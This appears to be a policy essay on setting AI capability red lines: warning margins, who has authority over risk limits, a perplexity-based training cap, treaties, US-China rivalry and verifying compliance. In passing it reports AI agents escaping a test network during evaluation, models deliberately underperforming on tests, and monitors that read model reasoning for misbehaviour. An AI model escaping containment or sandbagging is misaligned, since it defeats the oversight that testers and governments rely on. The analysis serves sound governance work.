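Wider margins give more time and protect against errors in the estimated growth rate, but they also flag more harmless models. Officials can limit the cost by attaching inexpensive measures to the outer line, such as more frequent tests and tighter security for the model's files, and reserving a halt in development for a line much closer to the danger. The cost-loss rule supports this, because a cheap precaution is worthwhile at a probability too low to justify an expensive one.

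Incident reports avoid some of the weaknesses of tests because they describe what AI systems have already done, so nobody has to elicit the behaviour. They come after the event, but a minor incident can give warning of a major one, and one organisation's report can alert others. METR and OpenAI published their detailed reports on the Hugging Face attack on 26 August, four weeks after AISI discovered its own incident. If OpenAI had privately told other testers within days how its agents got out, AISI might have restricted its agents' internet access in time. However, somebody has to notice an incident before it can be reported, and an agent that transferred less data might have gone unnoticed.

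Forecasts can extend the lead time by giving warning before any test does. However, AISI expected Zero Energy to last, and thezvi reports that METR's own team did not expect to find substantial acceleration at Anthropic. Both forecasts underestimated the pace of progress, so planners have some reason to assume faster growth than the central estimate. At a doubling every three months, the margin in the example would be 12. Forecasts are most useful when they give a probability and a date, such as a 20% chance that a model will cross the red line within six months. Officials can put that number into the cost-loss rule and later check the forecaster's record.

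Governments and developers gain most by agreeing on responses in advance. AISI contained its incident in about an hour but needed around two months to make testing safer. An agreement could similarly impose temporary restrictions as soon as a test is positive, while people work out a permanent solution. The warning would then only need to leave enough time to put the restrictions in place. Suppose that took a month and testers examined models every month, which might be possible since METR takes one to two weeks per evaluation. The margin would fall from about 7 to 2.1 if abilities double every four months, and from 3.7 to 1.8 if they double every seven. Experts who disagreed about how fast AI was improving could therefore set almost the same warning line.

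## Who has the authority to turn expert findings into limits

Experts could agree on where a warning line should lie and still have no power to make a developer stop at it. They may also have no right to do so, because expertise in AI qualifies a person to find out how dangerous a capability is, but not to decide how much danger people should accept.

### Can experts say what is acceptable?

Suppose a panel finds that releasing a model would lead to one extra mass-casualty attack every 1,000 years. That finding doesn't settle whether anyone should release the model, because purely factual statements never imply what people ought to do, a point that goes back to the philosopher David Hume. To set a limit, somebody has to weigh the attack against the medicines or software repairs that the model would make possible, and decide whether the people who gain may impose a risk on those who don't.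 Knowing more than a bus driver about how such an attack might happen doesn't give a virologist a better claim to decide whether the driver should bear the risk.

Philosophers of science have long doubted that facts and values separate neatly. In "The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments" (1953), Richard Rudner argued that evidence never proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must judge that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. People rightly want more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Rudner also asked how sure Manhattan Project scientists needed to be that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction.

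An ordinary statistical test can hide the same judgement. Suppose 40 people attempt a harmless laboratory task with a model and 40 attempt it without. Twelve succeed with the model and eight without it. By the usual standard, which allows a false alarm one time in 20 when there is no effect, the difference is not significant, and the researchers may report "no significant uplift". But the data are compatible with anything from a fall of 9 percentage points in the success rate to a rise of 29. Researchers who apply this standard to work on pathogens are choosing, perhaps without noticing, to limit false alarms while doing little, in a study this small, to avoid missing a real danger.

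Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses. They can report a probability and leave the decision to whoever has to act. Testers could report, for example, a 30% chance that a model has reached a threshold, without declaring whether it has. Rudner had anticipated this reply, arguing that a scientist who reports 30% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 30%.

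Heather Douglas added in 2000 that value judgements enter even earlier, when researchers classify what they see. Pathologists who examined the same rat liver slides from a dioxin study disagreed about which ones showed cancer. Counting borderline cases as cancer makes researchers more likely to overstate the danger and less likely to understate it. AI testers make a similar choice when a test record suggests, but does not prove, that a model deliberately underperformed. In reply to such arguments, Gregor Betz pointed out in 2013 that scientists can hedge their findings until what remains is beyond reasonable doubt. However, a finding that the risk is "between 1% and 60%" may be of little use to a minister.

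Rudner and Douglas are probably right that experts can't avoid every value judgement, but that doesn't give experts the authority to decide how much risk is acceptable. Whoever has that authority has a reason to tell testers in advance which mistake is worse, and by how much. Whoever sets this ratio is responsible for it, and testers only have to apply it. For example, if a government regards a missed danger as 50 times as bad as a false alarm, testers should flag a model whenever the chance that it is dangerous exceeds 1 in 51, or about 2%.

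### Pielke's four roles

In *The Honest Broker* (2007), the political scientist Roger Pielke describes four ways a scientist can advise, using the example of a visitor who wants somewhere to eat. A "pure scientist" offers research on nutrition and leaves the visitor to apply it. A "science arbiter" answers factual questions, such as which restaurants are open. An "issue advocate" recommends one restaurant. An "honest broker" sets out the full range of restaurants, with prices and distances, and lets the visitor choose. Pielke thinks a democracy needs all four, but he objects to "stealth issue advocacy", in which scientists present the policy they prefer as if the science required it.

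The scientists who proposed red lines in Beijing were open advocates. The UN panel mostly acts as an arbiter. Hardly anyone has acted as an honest broker. An honest broker might give ministers four possible limits on biological capability and estimate how many attacks each would prevent, which research it would block and how easily inspectors could check it. The panel's mandate to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" seems to allow this. Choosing the four options would still involve judgement, since ministers are unlikely to consider a limit left off the list.

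Pielke also explains when facts can settle a policy. If a tornado is approaching a room full of people, they all want to survive, so once they know its path they know what to do. In a dispute over abortion, more information does not bring agreement, because people disagree about values. Campaigners for red lines often treat AI like the tornado, and they would be right if extinction were certain. But an actual limit means giving up definite benefits to reduce a disputed risk, and people who agree on the size of that risk may still disagree about how much to give up. Evidence that made the danger more certain would make the decision more like the tornado case.

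### When scientists set the rules themselves

Scientists have occasionally set limits on their own. In 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues to postpone certain experiments that combined genes from different organisms, and researchers largely complied. In February 1975, scientists meeting at Asilomar in California agreed to resume most of this work, with stricter containment for experiments judged more dangerous. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines along these lines in 1976. The scientists understood the hazard better than any legislature did, and they could stop the experiments because they were running them.

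About 400 researchers from 34 countries called for containment standards on 13 October 2026. They proposed an international body that would cover AI systems capable of cyberattacks and keep a registry, eventually public, of significant security incidents. They also want organisations that build or test such systems to adopt strict containment immediately, while governments work out formal oversight. In their view, voluntary commitments are not enough. Containment is well suited to expert judgment because whether an agent can get out of a test network is largely a technical question, but someone must still decide how small the chance of escape has to be.

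The main weakness of this answer is that nobody gave the scientists a mandate. After Asilomar, Senator Edward Kennedy complained that scientists alone had decided to impose the moratorium and to lift it. The organisers had also kept biological weapons and wider ethical questions largely off the agenda, which a public body would have found hard to justify. The comparison with AI is weak on the point that mattered most in practice, because most of the 1974 experiments depended on universities and public grants. A few companies run the frontier AI laboratories, and the letter's signatories cannot stop a training run there.

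### What governments can and cannot settle

Governments, unlike scientists, can pass laws, punish developers who break them and make those developers compensate victims. In a democracy, voters can remove a government that accepts too much risk or too little. The EU already uses some of these powers through the AI Act. Its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said in October that the Act was enough to deal with risks from rogue AI systems, a few days before the 400 researchers asked for an international body.

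But a government answers only to its own citizens, and the danger crosses borders. An American president could weigh American jobs against American deaths and ignore everyone else. Governments also want powerful AI for their own purposes, including military ones. António Guterres warned in November that the ability to turn AI into a weapon is concentrated in two countries and a few companies, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*.

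National limits can also change with an election. *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* (do Rosario, 2026) notes that President Trump opposes broad restrictions, while the Democrats' victories in the midterm elections could lead to new attempts at safety legislation. Testers' access to models also depends on who governs. The Trump administration blocked American laboratories from giving the UK's AISI early access to their models until 11 October 2026.

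### Pachocki's proposal and the developers' case

Developers are the first to see a new ability in a model, and they can halt a training run the same day without waiting for a vote or a treaty. If the few companies building the most advanced models all agreed to stop at the same point, they could have a working limit long before diplomats had drafted an international agreement.

On 22 November, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and use the comparison to inform shared safety standards (*Perplexity and Intelligence*, 2026). He published OpenAI's measurements, although they show competitors where the company stands, and hopes this will help build "a shared scientific basis for future pacing efforts".

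Under the proposal, developers would commit to staying within a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached "a certain concrete milestone" (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to the tools that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. He expects the existing tools to become less reliable as models improve. He also wants developers to agree, before anyone first uses such models, on how to evaluate them and how to test each other's arguments that they are safe.

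Pachocki chose a general measure mainly because nobody knows which abilities will come next, so developers "may not be testing for them today". A limit on general ability might catch a danger that nobody has thought of, which a threshold for cyberattacks cannot do. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) points out that the range in which he expects new abilities, 0.68 to 0.70, is an extrapolation and not the proposed cap. He did not name a first limit or a date. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, endorsed the essay, but no agreement between companies accompanied it.

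Critics quickly found technical problems. One is that the published figures are averages per token, and models divide text into tokens of different lengths. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, so that −ln *q*, summed over its tokens, is 800 for both. If one model splits the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,300, their scores are 0.80 and about 0.62, and a limit of 0.70 would stop only the second. Davidmanheim says this would make Anthropic's models look closer to any fixed limit than OpenAI's. OpenAI staff replied that this is easy to adjust for, and it is, because developers can divide by the number of characters instead. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief also thinks different laboratories' scores can't be compared directly.

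A harder problem is that perplexity measures only *pretraining*, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then train it further to reason and carry out tasks. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi observes from OpenAI's own graph that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little in perplexity, despite almost three years of rapid progress between them. A limit set just beyond GPT-4 in 2023 would therefore have allowed nearly all of that progress. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman adds that laboratories would keep discovering better methods during a pause, so capability could jump once the limit lifted. He would rather cap computing power. He also doubts that anyone will soon know how to show that resuming is safe. If he is right, the pause would have no agreed end.

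Even a perfect metric would not settle who has the authority to set limits. In the central paragraph, developers make the commitment, and Pachocki names no outside judge of whether they have reached the milestone. The people who would profit from continuing would decide how much risk everyone else bears. They would also face pressure to break their commitment. Fauchet (2026) writes in *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises* that voluntary limits reward whoever ignores them. According to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), Guterres had made a similar point in September, saying that "isolated, unverifiable and unevenly applied" pauses would not solve the problem.

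### Dividing the decision under a treaty

A treaty can have one body assess the scientific evidence and another decide what to do about it. The UN Convention on Psychotropic Substances of 1971 does this for drugs. The World Health Organization assesses how harmful a substance is and how strongly people become dependent on it, and the convention makes its assessments "determinative as to medical and scientific matters". A commission of governments then decides, by a two-thirds majority, whether to control the substance, and may also consider economic, social and legal factors. Countries do not have to negotiate a new treaty for each drug.

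An AI treaty could copy this division. Governments would write the tolerated level of risk into the treaty, a standing technical body would determine which models exceed it, and member states would vote on the consequences. Of the four answers, this one best fits the argument about facts and values, because the experts' findings would carry legal weight but governments would decide what risk is acceptable. A permanent staff could also revise its tests as models improved, which would be hard for a panel that meets to write an annual report.

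The main problem is that no such body exists, and it would have little power unless the United States and China joined it and gave its staff entry. It might also be too slow. In January 2019 the World Health Organization recommended removing cannabis from the strictest category of an older drug convention, and governments accepted this by 27 votes to 25 in December 2020. If an AI ability doubled every four months, it would grow about 45-fold in the 22 months between the recommendation and the vote. An AI body would need the power to impose a temporary hold as soon as it had a finding, with governments voting afterwards on whether to keep the hold. States might refuse to give experts that power, since a hold of even two months could make a leading company lose its position.

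### What governments had agreed by December 2026

| Initiative in 2026 | Who took part | What they committed to |
|---|---|---|
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, Geneva, 6–7 July | 170 countries, with companies and civil society | Nothing binding; the co-chairs published a summary |
| US–China dialogue, announced 25 September | The two governments | Further talks and a channel for AI incidents |
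| White House accord, 29 September | President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI | Internal controls and outside auditing, without legal force |
| Paris Declaration on AI safety and security, 9 November | Nine governments and nine companies | A common evaluation framework, mechanisms for shutting models down and the exchange of incident reports |
| UN Secretary-General's call, 23 and 24 November | António Guterres | Nothing yet; he asked states to develop a framework within a year |

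The Paris Declaration contains no capability threshold, and the participants in the other four initiatives announced none.

*We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* (Finlay, 2026) calls for independent tests of new systems "against agreed thresholds of what they can do" before release. Finlay wrote the article with Costa Rica's technology minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, and the two co-led the safety discussions in Geneva. They were asking for agreed thresholds in September, so the July meeting had evidently not set any. They also complain that the scientists who study the risks and the diplomats who negotiate have no structured way to talk to each other, and want a formal channel between the UN panel and the Dialogue before it meets again in May 2027.

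The American government called its talks with China a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while China's statement called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange was due by November. A channel for incidents could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding if an AI agent from one country attacked a network in the other, but the governments would use it only after something had gone wrong.

Trump called the White House accord "morally binding". Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* describes it as a legally unenforceable agreement that emphasises self-regulation. Altman said in November that discussing perplexity could further the accord's goals, which suggests the companies had not yet agreed on a measure.

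The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) is the most detailed of the texts and is strongest on what developers must be able to do. Developers commit to mechanisms that can shut down models within their control, "including during training and internal use", and to disclosing capabilities, limitations and known risks. They promise less on outside testing, supporting independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and consistently with existing arrangements, so a company could sign without changing much. The signatories also agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format, which would let institutes compare results.

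The declaration's section on early warning uses the term for alerts about incidents and other signs of approaching harm, not for capability levels that trigger action. The signatories do not commit to a permanent mechanism for such alerts, and promise only to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help". Britain, France, Canada and Japan signed, as did OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The United States, China, Google, Meta and xAI are not on the list published on 10 November. Two weeks later, President Emmanuel Macron said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed.

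At a special summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November, Guterres asked states to develop "within the next year" a multilateral framework with "independent and credible oversight", according to Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*. He repeated much of this to the Security Council the next day, where he asked for common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to evaluate and verify risks, Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports. His envoy for technology, Amandeep Singh Gill, said the framework would be a structure that countries could use to build their own safety institutions, not a treaty or a regulation, according to Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to pursue the framework.

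With less than a month left, governments are not on track to meet the end-of-2026 deadline that the Global Call for AI Red Lines set. They have not agreed on a list of red lines or on enforcement, and even the timetable Guterres proposes runs to late 2027. The campaign can claim some influence on the agenda. By November, 32 states and the European Commission had backed a call by Norway and Finland for control of frontier models, according to Head Topics. Several of the year's texts also mention loss of control as a danger, but supporting control in general commits a government to very little.

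### Rivalry between the United States and China

Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) described relations in July, before the two governments announced their dialogue. Whether rivals can accept a common limit depends partly on what each thinks it would gain by breaking one. Suppose a country scores the four possible outcomes like this:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
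|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 3 | 0 |
| Country races | 4 or 2 | 1 |

If the country's leaders think that racing alone would bring a decisive advantage, they score it 4. Racing then beats holding back whatever the rival does, so even perfect knowledge that the rival complies would not persuade them to comply too. If they believe that racing alone would probably end in a disaster that harmed them as well, they might score it 2. Now holding back is the better choice, provided they are more than 50% confident that the rival will do the same. (With confidence *q*, holding back scores 3*q* on average and racing scores 2*q* + (1 − *q*), and the two are equal at *q* = ½.)

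Scientific agreement about the danger can make racing alone less attractive, while inspections can give each side more confidence in the other. In 1958 the nuclear powers began with inspections because they already knew what a bomb could do. With AI, governments may first need to be convinced of the danger. Joint research by American and Chinese scientists could help, because each government would find it harder to dismiss the results as the other's propaganda.

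Other countries can also change the incentives to comply. Macron told the Bridgetown summit that access to markets should depend on agreeing to the Paris principles. A large enough group of importing countries could make it expensive for any developer to ignore a limit, though this would have less effect on a government that wants AI mainly for military use.

### Countries that do not build frontier models

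Most countries would live with the consequences of a limit they had no part in setting. Yeni Şafak's *UN chief warns AI is transforming warfare, urges action on autonomous weapons* reports that Guterres complained that poorer countries have had hardly any say in how AI develops, though it will increasingly affect their economies. Poorer countries are also less able to cope when something goes wrong. Gill cited a count of about 500 incident response teams in high-income countries and six in low-income ones.

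The moral case for including countries without frontier developers is that people who bear a risk should have a say in whether others may create it. In practice, though, giving every state an equal vote would match neither the risk nor the power to reduce it. With nearly 200 votes, countries without a single frontier developer could outvote the two where almost all of them work, and those two would probably leave. If the two decided alone, they could set a limit that suited their own defences and exposed everyone else. An AI treaty could instead require a majority of the countries that build frontier models and a majority of those that do not, just as tightening the ozone treaty requires majorities among both developing and industrialised countries.

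A delegation that can't judge the evidence gains little from having a vote. Finlay and Bogantes Zamora therefore propose a trust fund, similar to the one that supports the IPCC, to help poorer countries pay to participate. The Bridgetown summit also concentrated on this problem. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports a proposal for regional pools of AI chips that would give countries a basic level of computing power. Guterres also wants countries to be able to test AI under local conditions, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026). Local testing would improve safety directly, because a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in a language its developer hardly tested.

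### Experts who work for developers

Some of the people who know most about frontier models work for the companies that build them, and many own company shares. They may understate a danger to avoid delay, or overstate one if strict rules would keep smaller competitors out. Pachocki's proposal shows how hard it is to infer motives from a position. A limit just ahead of the most advanced model might hurt OpenAI a lot, because it would stop the leader first and let others catch up. But it might protect OpenAI if companies could continue only with monitoring technology that only the richest laboratories could develop.

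Excluding experts with ties to AI developers would remove the only people who have worked with unreleased models. The International Agency for Research on Cancer, which classifies substances by whether they cause cancer, has a better rule. An expert with a conflict of interest can attend as an "invited specialist" and share knowledge, but cannot draft the text on cancer data or take part in the evaluation. An AI body could let a developer's scientists explain how a test worked, then ask them to leave before the other experts decided whether the model had crossed a threshold.

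This would not remove every bias. Academic researchers may depend on a company for funding or computing power, and officials may want their country's firms to win. Staff at the laboratories also need protection if they disagree with what their employer tells the body. In the Paris Declaration, governments promise confidential channels for employees to raise concerns without legal or professional retaliation. If they keep that promise, an outside body might learn what a company's official representative left out.

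### Checking that developers comply

Fauchet asks who should monitor compliance: companies, governments or an independent body. The answer matters less if anyone could repeat the check. To verify a perplexity limit, for example, inspectors could run a model on a secret text and calculate the score themselves. They would need the pretrained model from before its later training, which developers rarely share. They would also have to check that the developer had not handed over an older, weaker model. They could use a *cryptographic hash*, a short code that is computed from a file and changes if the file is altered, to check whether the model they tested is the one from which the developer built its product.

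None of this would reveal a model that the developer never declared. To find one, inspectors could audit a random sample of the jobs a data centre has run, and a small sample would be enough if the penalties were large. If they examine one training run in ten, a developer that breaks the limit once has a 10% chance of getting caught, so the fine has to exceed ten times what it gains by cheating. No court could collect such a fine from a company that expects to earn hundreds of billions of dollars from being first. Inspectors would have to examine most large runs, or governments would need a non-financial penalty, such as cutting off the company's supply of chips.
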